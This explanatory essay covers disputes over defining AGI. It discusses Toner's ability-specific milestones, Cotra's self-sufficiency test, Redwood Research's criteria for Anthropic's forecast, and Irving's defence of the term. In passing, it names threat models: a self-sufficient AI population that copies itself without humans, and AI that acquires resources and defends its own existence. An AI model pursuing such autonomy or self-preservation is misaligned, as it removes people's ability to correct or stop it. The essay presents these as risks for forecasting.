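Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, would rather give up the term AGI. She says it was always a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, which didn't matter while AI was far from all of them. If abilities had improved evenly, a machine might have met all the definitions at about the same time, but progress has been jagged, with some abilities ahead of others. Serious people have dated AGI's arrival to April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others think it is at least ten years away.

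Toner suggests that people who expect a great change should name the ability that would cause it. Fully automated AI research might lead to an explosive growth in AI's abilities. AI as adaptable as people might cause permanent mass unemployment. Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people to supply its power and chips, and conscious AI would have moral claims on us. Naming the ability makes it clear which shortcomings matter. An AI that can't label a possum could still automate AI research, but being unable to learn from last month's experiments might prevent it from doing so.

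Cotra proposed the self-sufficiency milestone in January 2026. A self-sufficient AI population could keep its power stations and robots running, make more chips and go on copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. She thinks this might be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She wanted a vivid milestone because people can agree on a phrase like "virtually all cognitive tasks" while imagining completely different things.

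Another merit, which she doesn't mention, is that nobody has to list abilities or choose an aggregation rule, because a gap counts only if it would eventually stop the AIs. If they could get round a weakness, they would survive it, so this is a workaround standard tested in the physical world.

Current systems are far from passing. Cotra gave running a profitable vending machine as an example of something Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't do. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop that an AI managed by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too freely and lost $62,000 in the first four months.

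As a substitute for AGI, though, self-sufficiency depends on much besides cognition, including how many robots people build and whether they let AI run mines and chip factories. Cotra sees this as an advantage because she expects companies to automate those things as soon as they can. Someone who agrees with her about how clever the systems are but expects regulation or slow construction will give a later date. There will also be no clear test of self-sufficiency, and she predicts a period in which people do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without them.

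*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, sets out what would prove an existing forecast wrong. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that matched or exceeded those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood translates this into three abilities: fully or almost fully automating AI research, doing the same for remote scientific research at most companies in most relevant fields, and automating the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely. If AI clearly can't do any of these at the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed.

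In late 2025, the article's author gave about a 6% chance that powerful AI would exist by March 2027, and set out intermediate steps so that people could check progress earlier. To stay on course, AI would have to make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026, about five times as fast by September, and unnecessary by December. The author expected much slower progress. Extrapolating METR's trend suggested that by the end of 2026 models would complete 16-hour tasks with 50% reliability and three-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Models passed the three-hour figure in May, and by November the best could complete tasks of about a working week half the time. The 6% therefore looks too low now, though faster progress on self-contained tasks is still far from automating all remote office work.

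These proposals still require the choices that make AGI hard to define. "Vast majority" is an aggregation rule, and "Nobel Prize winners" is a comparison group. Whether an AI counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on what a company would prefer in a situation it will never face, and if the company keeps its best models private, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the milestone has been reached. But the disputes will be smaller, because people who disagree about whether AI has automated AI research are looking at the same laboratories, and many of them will agree on what should follow if it has.

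### Dangers that don't wait for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* keeps the term but lists other kinds of AI to watch for, some of which could arrive before AGI. One kind could design pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and another could carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids or banks. A third could operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its own existence. A fourth could conduct all AI research without people.

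None of these needs all ten abilities in the scheme. An AI could attack power grids without musical judgement, for example. The ten-gap example shows why this matters for anyone who plans to treat AGI as a warning. Suppose a particular danger requires three specific gaps to close, which takes 5.5 years on average. There is a 70% chance that the last of the ten gaps to close is one the danger doesn't need, in which case the danger arrives before strict AGI. Someone who declares AGI when half the gaps have closed will usually give the warning years early, because there is only an 8% chance that all three gaps are among the first five to close. No standard in between would suit every danger, because different dangers need different gaps to close.

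The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answers people who want to abandon the term "AGI" by saying that a useful term naturally grows vague as one nears its target. A family two hundred miles inland can choose the right road knowing only that they are going to "the seaside". Near the coast, they have to choose between the harbour and the beach, and the word is no longer specific enough. That doesn't mean it was a bad description of where they were going.

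Toner would accept most of this, since she thinks AGI was a helpful term twenty years ago. Irving's point counts against the suspicion that the confusion proves the idea was always empty. It also suggests that Toner's alternatives will need replacing too. One of them is "superintelligence", which she recommends for AI far beyond today's because such AI is still distant enough that a vague term causes no trouble. One of her readers replied that people had already begun to stretch that word.
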